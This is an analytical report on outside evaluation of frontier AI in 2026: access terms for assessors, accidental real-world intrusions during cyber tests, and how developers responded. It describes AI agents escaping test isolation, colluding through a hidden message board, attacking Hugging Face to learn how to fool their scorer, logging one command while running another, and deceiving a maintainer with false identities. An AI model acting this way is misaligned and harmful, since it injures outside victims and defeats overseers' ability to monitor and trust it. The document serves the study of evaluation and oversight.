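**Disputes and conflicts of interest.** It is also not known whether the agreements name anyone to settle disputes over scope or redactions, require assessors to disclose financial ties to OpenAI, or impose a cooling-off period before an assessor's staff can take a job there. In a dispute, Apollo's main remedy is to describe the conditions and limits of its work publicly.

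### An employee who isn't on the list

Suppose an engineer who isn't on Apollo's list tells an Apollo researcher in the corridor that OpenAI's software for monitoring its internal agents was off for nine days in August. She adds that someone later saw signs that an agent had tried to switch off a control during that time. If she is right, Apollo's claim about internal use is in doubt.

Before the researcher can discuss the matter with her in substance, he has to involve OpenAI or ask it to approve her for an interview. Either way, the company will probably learn that she approached him. She may decide to say nothing more, particularly after the events of October, and Apollo would then have only the hint she had already given.

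If OpenAI allows the conversation, what Apollo can publish depends on what it can prove:

| What happens next | What Apollo can publish |
|---|---|
| Apollo finds the nine-day gap in monitoring records it may already see | The gap, unless OpenAI requires a redaction on grounds of confidentiality |
| Apollo can't check, but OpenAI attests to the gap | The gap, on the strength of OpenAI's statement |
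| Apollo can't check, and OpenAI declines to attest | That OpenAI declined an attestation, and how this limits Apollo's conclusions |

In the last case, Apollo can't report what the engineer told it. A reader would learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but not whether it was a nine-day failure of monitoring or a trivial disagreement over a date. OpenAI might have a good reason to decline, for instance if the engineer had confused two systems. Apollo would probably consider that possibility, but its readers couldn't without knowing what the engineer had said.

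The power that the attestation rule gives OpenAI therefore depends heavily on Apollo's access to monitoring records. If the records cover August, Apollo can use the engineer's tip to decide where to look and never needs to quote her. If August falls outside the agreed period, Apollo needs OpenAI to extend its access or confirm the story. A better rule for serious allegations might let an assessor publish them as unconfirmed, without identifying the employee, next to the company's reply. Newspapers do something similar, although they sometimes get it wrong, and a company would reasonably want a chance to correct errors before publication.

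### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, thinks the programme offers far less than Altman promised. She told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, who she said "help you find your blind spots". None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

Korbak called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He is not neutral, since OpenAI had just dismissed him, but he knows better than most outsiders what its evaluators need. TecnoAndroid reports that Apollo itself considers employee-level access necessary for a truly independent assessment and describes its pilot as a first step towards it.

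OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. On X, Ahmad defended the access as "deep" and said it covered tools and models that matter most for assessing important safety claims.

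The industry has no standard, as Anthropic has also acknowledged, and that is a good reason for the four agreements to differ and for OpenAI to try several approaches. But OpenAI didn't need a standard to know what an employee can do. It also had METR's terms as an example, because Anthropic had announced them a month before OpenAI announced its own.

Starting small would be easier to defend if OpenAI didn't already know some of these evaluators well. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes the company's support for independent tests of early models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the company arranged outside tests of deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and how long a model can work on its own. Embedded work carries greater risks than those tests because embedded evaluators see more secrets. That could justify expanding access gradually, but OpenAI has given no dates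 for doing so.

OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, ITPro reports. Thezvi notes that it did so without mentioning Altman's promise. The agreements look generous compared with what the Accord requires but fall well short of what Altman said. Having made both promises, OpenAI could choose to report on the easier one.

Altman's promise still seems to have achieved something. No law forced OpenAI to let Apollo inspect its training records or METR search its largest run for faults, and these assessments could reveal problems that tests of finished models would miss. Thezvi is glad the programme exists and thinks the assessors are credible, but insists that it doesn't meet the September commitment. That is a fair judgement, since the final wording kept the promise to admit evaluators but dropped "employee-like access".

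### OpenAI's terms and METR's terms at Anthropic

METR now deals with both OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes differences in their terms easier to see. The table compares OpenAI's agreements with the best terms Anthropic offers. Where OpenAI's terms differ by assessor, the table mostly uses Apollo's, which are the most fully public. Anthropic's terms for SecureBio are worse than Apollo's in one important respect, because SecureBio can't publish without Anthropic's approval.

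| Term | OpenAI's assessors | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point for access | What each agreed evaluation needs | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have |
| Grounds for withholding information | Technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
| Subject | Agreed claims and models for Apollo; one training run and OpenAI's monitoring for METR | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices |
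| Conversations with staff | Apollo speaks to approved staff and must involve OpenAI if others approach it | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague |
| Internal systems | Selected resources; no Slack, according to Von Arx | Company hardware, office space and internal tools |
| Using what staff say | Apollo needs an attestation or independent proof | No attestation rule reported |
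| Redaction | Confidential material, including evidence; not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Narrow categories defined in advance |
| Response to redactions | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions | METR can describe them and say whether they were justified |
| Length | Four months for Apollo; not established for the others | No minimum period reported |
| Payment | None for METR; not established for the others | None |

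## Outside tests that reached real companies, and what competence requires

Good terms of access don't stop an evaluator from making mistakes. In the spring and summer of 2026, AI models broke into real companies during security tests set up by an outside firm, Irregular. In late July, models under test at UK AISI tried to deceive real people. Both evaluators measure a model's skill at cyberattack by placing it in a simulated network and giving it something to find. The known damage was limited, but the victims had never agreed to take part. (The July attack on Hugging Face was a separate case, which arose in OpenAI's own testing.)

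### Irregular's tests

Irregular is a Tel Aviv start-up founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs. It raised $80 million in 2025 and says it earns millions a year, according to Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. It meant to keep the models in these tests off the internet, but an error left them connected, and models from four developers reached real systems.

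After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic stopped its security tests and reviewed 141,006 past runs. It found that in six of them, the earliest in April, its models had entered the systems of three organisations. One model obtained login details and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. Another published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

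Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published six days after the company identified the incidents, attributes the error to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access, and neither company knew this was wrong. Anthropic conceded that both companies could have checked the connection and read the records more thoroughly, and said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". By September it had reported a fourth incident.

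The other developers accepted less of the blame. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had entered a real website. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August, attributed it to the test set-up, and promised to review how it and outside testers agree on scope, isolation and monitoring. Meta confirmed a similar breach the next day, after a press report. A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and promised a full retrospective, according to Gold's (2026) *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*.

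Google took the longest to disclose what had happened. Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, but Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google said that Gemini had stopped each time before doing further damage. It saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The checks may well have limited the damage, but Gemini stopped only after it had got in. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* quotes a Google vice-president as saying that the company made sure the three victims knew.

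In August, Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It focuses on one scenario, in which an invented company's name matched a real web domain, and attributes the match to "human oversight". Irregular wrote that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but did not say how many there had been. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

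The timing of the post is more troubling. Irregular said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". It also says it told every affected developer in late July, which would include Google. Google said nothing publicly until September. Irregular may not have counted Google as relevant to the scenario it described. Still, an outside evaluator apparently knew that a customer's model had broken into three companies and let the customer decide whether to tell the public.

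### The UK AI Security Institute's runs

UK AISI compared seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions that the institute had not approved. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

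The institute had set up the test itself and deliberately allowed internet access, with the developers' filters against cyberattack switched off. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and the institute stopped the runs within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August and published its findings by 4 August.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the institute had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. Errors in some prompts led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The institute also hadn't told the agents what they must not do online. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes the institute's admission that clearer instruction might have prevented the behaviour.

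Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to which model is safer, because most of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

| Models | Who set up the test | Who noticed | When the public learned | Who accepted blame |
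|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | Irregular, with Anthropic's prompt | Anthropic, up to three months later | 30 July | Anthropic, jointly with Irregular |
| OpenAI's | Irregular | Irregular told OpenAI | 4 August | Irregular, for the name match |
| Meta's | Irregular | Irregular told Meta | 5 August, after a press report | Meta blamed Irregular |
| Google's | Irregular | Not established | 18 September, after a press report | Irregular said it had fixed the fault; Google said its checks had worked |
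| Anthropic's and OpenAI's | UK AISI | UK AISI, within three days | By 4 August | UK AISI, for its set-up |

No single firm was to blame for everything that went wrong in testing that summer. ComplexDiscovery points out that Irregular had no part in the Hugging Face attack, or in an incident involving the Chinese model Kimi, which a different firm was evaluating. UK AISI also made serious mistakes, but it disclosed the number of runs, the models and the dates, and it had no customers to wait for before doing so.

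### Eleven hours or 270

A test that harms nobody can still give a wrong answer, or several conflicting ones. In June 2026 METR tried to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the time a skilled person would need for a task that METR's method predicts the model will complete half the time. The model cheated on some of the tasks, and METR (2026) got three very different results depending on how it scored those attempts.

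| How METR scored cheating | Estimate | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not established |

Suppose, for example, that a model tries five very long tasks. It solves one honestly, fails one and cheats on three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 20 per cent and its time horizon seems to be shorter than these tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80 per cent and the horizon seems to be longer. Without the three cheated tasks, the rate is 50 per cent, but only two results remain. METR's real suite also has only five tasks, out of 228, that would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

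How to score a model that cheats on a test depends on what the reader wants to know. A customer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about dangerous abilities has less reason to do so, because the model might have succeeded without the shortcut. Counting every shortcut as success is probably worse, since it credits the model with work it didn't do.

If a company's safety framework required stronger safeguards at, say, 50 hours, whether this model needed them would depend entirely on the scoring rule. A company could quote the 11.3-hour figure accurately and still mislead readers. On that figure, GPT-5.6 Sol looks roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

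METR published all three figures and called none of them robust. Its broader judgement that the model was not far ahead of its rivals rested partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This was sensible, but it meant that an outside evaluator relied partly on the developer's own evidence.

### Recognised tests and ordinary use

Apollo's finding that GPT-5.5 often seemed to recognise a test is part of a wider problem. According to NPR, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe nobody is watching. The summer's incidents show the reverse problem, in which a model mistakes the real world for a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet and judged that publishing the harmful code there would be wrong. It then convinced itself that everything around it was simulated,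 and published the code. Bad behaviour in a test is therefore also hard to interpret, because a model may do things to a target it thinks is imaginary that it would refuse to do to a real one. But a model that mistakes a real target for an imaginary one can still hurt people. UK AISI says its evidence on what its agents believed is mixed.

Even when a model does not realise it is being tested, its results may not apply to ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results show much beyond the specific settings of the test. In the security tests, for example, evaluators switched off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. The results are therefore weak evidence about an ordinary customer's risk, but they may be stronger evidence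 about the risk for a developer's own staff, if those staff use models with fewer restrictions.

Mallen thinks the tests have some value. He sees fairly strong evidence that current models that cheat are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond the task. That is reassuring, but the evidence applies only to current models and has to be collected again for each new one.

### What competence requires

**Secure test environments.** Evaluators need to contain the models they test as well as design good tests. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), to which Irregular's founders contributed, set out best practices for testing dangerous abilities. UK AISI had already published a method for isolating models that treats network access as a separate risk. In July, AISI's agents never broke into its internal systems, but AISI had left them free to act on outsiders.

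Cutting every connection may make a model look less dangerous than it is, because real attackers use the internet. UK AISI now requires a reason for any access and is building finer controls. It will also check that a task can be solved by the permitted route, and introduce monitoring that can block an action during a test.

Live monitoring matters because break-ins were so rare, occurring in only six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs. Someone who read a random 1 per cent of the records would have had about a 6 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the six (1 − 0.99⁶). For a 95 per cent chance, they would have needed to read about 39 per cent, or some 55,000 records. Irregular adds that software built to flag attacks is little help when attacking is the task. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec replied in The Record that solving this is essentially Irregular's job.

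**Staff and time.** Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that other evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice, and he expects the problem to get worse. Nobody has shown that haste caused Irregular's error, but a team with three days has little time to recheck every name and connection. According to a UK AISI summary, the French evaluation institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out which decision a test is meant to inform. An evaluator with four days might then do one test properly and skip three others.

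Evaluators need to test a model without its safeguards to learn what it can do, and with them to learn what a customer could make it do. To assess risks inside the company, they also need the version and tools that staff use. The tools can change the results considerably. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on OpenAI's long cyberattack tests when the surrounding software condensed earlier work so that the model could keep track of it.

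METR's three figures are a good model for how other evaluators can state uncertainty. A single number would have been easier to use, but readers would not have seen the choice that produced it.

Finally, evaluators themselves need checking. UK AISI is auditing its own earlier tests for similar behaviour, and it and Anthropic have both planned independent reviews by METR. METR is capable, but it depends on Anthropic for access, and relying on one small nonprofit to review everyone leaves no one to review METR itself.

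### OpenAI's guidance and the evaluators' standards

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook mostly concerns what makes a test result valid. Under it, a report should state what claim the test supports, which model and tools the evaluator used, and how much time and computing power the model got. The report should also describe how the evaluator checked for cheating, refusals, answers the model had already seen, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. METR's June report met much of this guidance by showing how far the estimate depended on the treatment of cheating.

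OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least one baseline with Codex, its own agent software. This seems reasonable as a minimum, because a model tested with poor tools can look weaker than it is. The guidance doesn't discourage other methods, though it would be a problem if it did.

OpenAI's May guidance now looks incomplete on broken tasks. In it, OpenAI treats them as a reason a model may score too low, but at UK AISI, tasks that seemed impossible may have pushed agents towards deceiving people. The guidance also doesn't discuss how to keep a test from reaching outsiders, which OpenAI addressed only after the summer's incidents.

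Evaluators' own standards cover the evaluator's position in more detail than OpenAI's guidance does. AEF-1 covers working conditions and conflicts of interest, which is why readers know that SecureBio had four days to test Astra. METR opened its report on an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, by disclosing that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. A report could satisfy every item on OpenAI's list without mentioning either fact. OpenAI controls the time and the contract, so its guidance would have been most useful on these subjects.

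Government institutes have also started to write guidance. NAAIMES (2026), a network of such institutes, guides outside evaluators through a test step by step, from choosing its purpose to drawing out a model's full abilities. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends publishing as much as possible by default, so that others can judge the work and repeat it where feasible. OpenAI wants similar detail, subject to security and confidentiality.

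### Accreditation, and experts with ties

None of this guidance stops a poor evaluator from finding work. Accreditation might, if an outside body checked evaluators against set requirements and could withdraw its approval. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) call for the government to license independent verifiers. They point out that the public knew about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents only because those companies chose to report them. Google's silence until September supports their argument. Freedman runs an organisation that campaigns for such verifiers, so he isn't a neutral judge of their proposal.

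A system based on credentials would probably have approved both Irregular and UK AISI in the spring of 2026, because Irregular had leading developers as customers and UK AISI had published its own security methods. An accreditor would have had to inspect the test environments, and inspect them again as models improved. It could also require evaluators to report any breach to the accreditor and the victims within a few days. Under that rule, someone other than Irregular and its customers would have known about the Gemini breach by early August.

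Skill at finding faults is harder to certify because the science is unsettled, but one option is to test the evaluators. The US standards agency NIST has launched a programme that evaluates models on data kept hidden from them, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. An accreditor could similarly plant ten known faults in a model and count how many each evaluator finds. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, but if a team found only two, the accreditor would have reason to doubt its skill.

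The accreditor would need experts, and most of them have ties to the industry. NPR reports that METR shares a research centre with some developers' staff. METR has also disclosed that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Even the framework in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on workshops that included people from frontier developers.

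A firm that hopes to keep selling tests to a developer has a more lasting conflict of interest than a former employee, whose loyalties may fade. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes the firm as a trusted partner to OpenAI and Anthropic. Irregular's tests may be technically excellent, but readers should treat them as part of the developers' own testing. Someone who doesn't sell to those developers should judge whether the results justify a release.

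## What companies did when the findings were bad

A company that learns of a serious fault in one of its models can fix the fault, delay the model, restrict who may use it, or tell the public. It can also dispute the finding, give the evaluator less access next time, or release the model anyway. Most companies do several of these at once. Delays and restrictions are better evidence of good faith than the other responses, because they reduce revenue and may let a rival get ahead. Disclosure may bring little more than embarrassment.

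Some responses are hard to classify. A company that suspends outside testing after an accident may be protecting the public, but it also reduces what outsiders can find out.

### The early version of Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. According to Apollo's *A Science of Scheming*, this version engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model Apollo had previously studied. Apollo advised against releasing it. Anthropic published the advice in May, when it released a later version of the model, and said it had largely dealt with the problem.

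Anthropic deserves some credit for this, since few companies would publish an evaluator's advice against their own model. But Apollo's published finding covers only the early version, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's claim that the later one was better. Giving up an early version is also fairly easy for a company that was going to replace it anyway. The case doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the fault had survived further training.

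### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents with reduced safeguards and meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another.

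The agents could still install software through an internal service called Artifactory. Some that were stuck on their tasks found they could leave messages for one another there by using the messages as folder names. They also found ways to reach the internet through it. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed online, and the next day agents began breaking in by uploading malicious datasets. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

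OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that at first reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission to proceed. Some other agents declined to take part.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a similar message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. The security team rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board, though the people leading the response did not know the board existed. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

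Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. It also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's own systems led OpenAI staff to the agents. They connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed this the next day.

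Disclosing within one day is fast, but OpenAI had little to gain by waiting, because the victim had already made the attack public and law enforcement might have traced it. The disclosure came about eight weeks after the first signs in late May.

OpenAI also changed its description of the models. On 21 July it blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and an "even more capable" pre-release model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August it called the second model an internal research model not intended for public release. If the August description is correct, a promise to test models before release would not have covered the model that did most of the damage.

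In an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol dated 9 July, two days before the attack began, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with. That may well have been correct, since only about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on Sol. But a favourable finding about Sol was not evidence about the other model in the same test.

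### What METR and Redwood Research could see

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry. Two METR researchers and a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000, for the analysis. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, sets out the terms.

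| Subject | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Messages between agents | More than 70,000 messages and files from the main board |
| Records of what agents did and reasoned | About 1,300 transcripts |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| The main model | No access, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it |
| OpenAI's systems | No direct access, but they could ask for data |
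| Events in May, and the break-in at OpenAI after 13 July | Outside the agreed scope |
| Safeguards, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned repairs | Outside the agreed scope |

The inquiry's scope left out some of the most awkward subjects for OpenAI, such as its response to the early warnings and whether its repairs would work. OpenAI covered these in its own report, which METR did not see before publication and did not check. OpenAI also added one of the inquiry's seven questions, which asked whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the behaviour. The question was reasonable, but a "yes" would move some of the blame away from the model.

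Within that scope, METR checked whether the transcripts OpenAI had chosen were complete. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this sample might be incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts from a simpler, broader search. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that had sent it. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

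Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR reports that the agents reading the transcripts made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. METR noticed no deliberate lies but wasn't confident it would have caught them.

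OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR's private report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. It also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. METR changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

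In a footnote, METR admits that it needs good relations with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators after future incidents. These concerns affected some of its judgement calls in drafting, although it stands by its substantive claims. It is unusually candid of METR to say this. It also confirms that an evaluator can feel pressure to protect its access even when it takes no fee and the company cooperates well, as METR says OpenAI did. (OpenAI dismissed its main contact for the inquiry, Tomek Korbak, that autumn.)

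### What the agents were trying to do

The early explanation was that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. In late July Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR reached a different conclusion, because within hours of setting up the board the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any of their tasks and didn't need to steal it.

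The agents had read the published description of ExploitGym, which led them to believe that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the flags they already had would have passed, and the hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face had no need to do so.

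About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group.

OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking up solutions, but it also describes their preoccupation with the scorer, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis. The difference still affects the remedy. A company can deal with agents that steal answers by hiding the answers better, but agents that try to fool the scorer may also tamper with the records that evaluators rely on.

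In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, METR found that an agent had run one command while making the record show another. All of these cases were small trials and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. An evaluator who receives records of a model's behaviour therefore also needs a way to check that the model hasn't altered them.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and began to isolate its test environments more strictly. It now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and tests that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It had such monitoring in July but wasn't using it on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

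That is plausible, but a different tool had raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call let the evaluation continue. A new rule may be more useful: for the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the June alert had counted as severe, this rule would probably have stopped the tests two weeks before the attack.

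OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. The incident gave it good reason to. Before the attack, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Fixing the test alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI had also found that some of its training rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in ways it had not intended.

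METR's inquiry did not cover these repairs, but METR has separately tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal monitoring systems and found new weaknesses in each.

### METR's inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic also asked METR to investigate after Anthropic's models entered real companies' systems during Irregular's tests. The terms look better than OpenAI's. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026), METR may examine records from outside the incident period, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

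The inquiry was useful before METR had published anything, because a company that knows an outsider will read its files has a good reason to read them more carefully itself. Anthropic's first search of its records, in July, had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Its staff found these tests in August while collecting material for METR, and with them a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

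If the eight weeks began in early September, they ended in early November. METR did not appear to have published a report on the incidents by early December. METR's list of updates from late November doesn't include one, but the list also omits its report on Hugging Face, so this is weak evidence that none was published. The two sides may have extended the inquiry.

Anthropic has also published its own assessments. In October it called Mythos 5's behaviour in the UK AISI tests severe, as Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*. Anthropic did not need to be that harsh about a model it had already released to some customers. But until METR publishes its findings, the public must rely mostly on the company's word for what its models did in Irregular's tests and why.

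### Pauses and restrictions

**OpenAI in August.** After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. It wrote that this came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures. The pause lasted two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and the company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. Two days earlier, it had told the public that this run was still on hold.

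OpenAI also delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra, partly because the model was skilled at cyberattacks. It began releasing Astra on 3 September but limited the full cyberattack abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A restriction like this costs less than a longer delay because the company can still sell everything else the model does.

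On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and within five days announced a pause of all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. If so, OpenAI took more than five days to act.

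A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. This is probably the most striking response of the year, because OpenAI's own staff made the finding and the model is not known to have harmed anyone outside the company, although the public learned of the decision from the press.

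After its July disclosure, Anthropic halted outside cyberattack tests of unreleased models and briefly halted its own. It also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. By 31 August the outside tests and most of the training had resumed, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards against cyberattack must now follow a set of practices. These include confirming that each task is solvable, watching the model in real time, and telling it not to use the internet, rather than only telling it that it has no access. In the tests that led to the break-ins, Anthropic had told its models only that they had no access. It now thinks this false statement may have led them to doubt that the systems they saw were real.

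Anthropic tested whether flawed training could have contributed. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments (the simulated tasks in which a model earns its rewards) that models could pass by cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. These results support the decision to pause the riskier environments, but Anthropic ran the experiment itself and uses it to argue that its earlier precautions prevented worse incidents.

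| Finding | Who made it | When the public learned | Main response | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face saw the attack; OpenAI traced it to its own agents | From Hugging Face on 16 July; from OpenAI on 21 July | Training pause, repairs | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| GPT-6 Astra's skill at cyberattack | OpenAI | Before release | Delay, then limited release | Release began on 3 September; limits stayed |
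| Claude models entered real systems | Anthropic | 6 days after discovery for three incidents; by 9 September for a fourth, found in August | Halt to outside tests, partial training pause | Mostly, by 31 August |
| An OpenAI agent got past an internet filter | OpenAI | Within 5 days | Wider pause | Not established |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its limits in tests | OpenAI | From the press, 28 September | October release shelved | Not established |

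It is unclear whether rivals gained from these pauses. Neither company has published how far its pauses set it back, and outsiders can't easily separate the effect of a few lost weeks from everything else that affects a model's release date. OpenAI and Anthropic also held back some of their training at around the same time in August. In the two-firm example, a firm loses much less by keeping a promise when its rival keeps one too. But the pauses overlapped only because two separate sets of accidents happened to coincide, so neither company could have counted on it.

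### Releases that went ahead

A release against an evaluator's explicit advice would be the clearest evidence against a company. None of the releases discussed here was such a case, but evaluators who need a developer's approval to publish might be unable to disclose one.

In a weaker example, Apollo Research declined in February 2026 to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released the model without one. One of the few specialists in AI deception had therefore not vouched for the model, though declining to give a verdict is not the same as objecting. Anthropic's policy did not require the company to wait.

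Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November is closer to a dispute over a finding. Days earlier, METR had found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi called this decision indefensible given METR's evidence that AI was greatly speeding up Anthropic's research. He acknowledged that METR's main estimate referred to a newer internal model, but he considered that model reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in ability.

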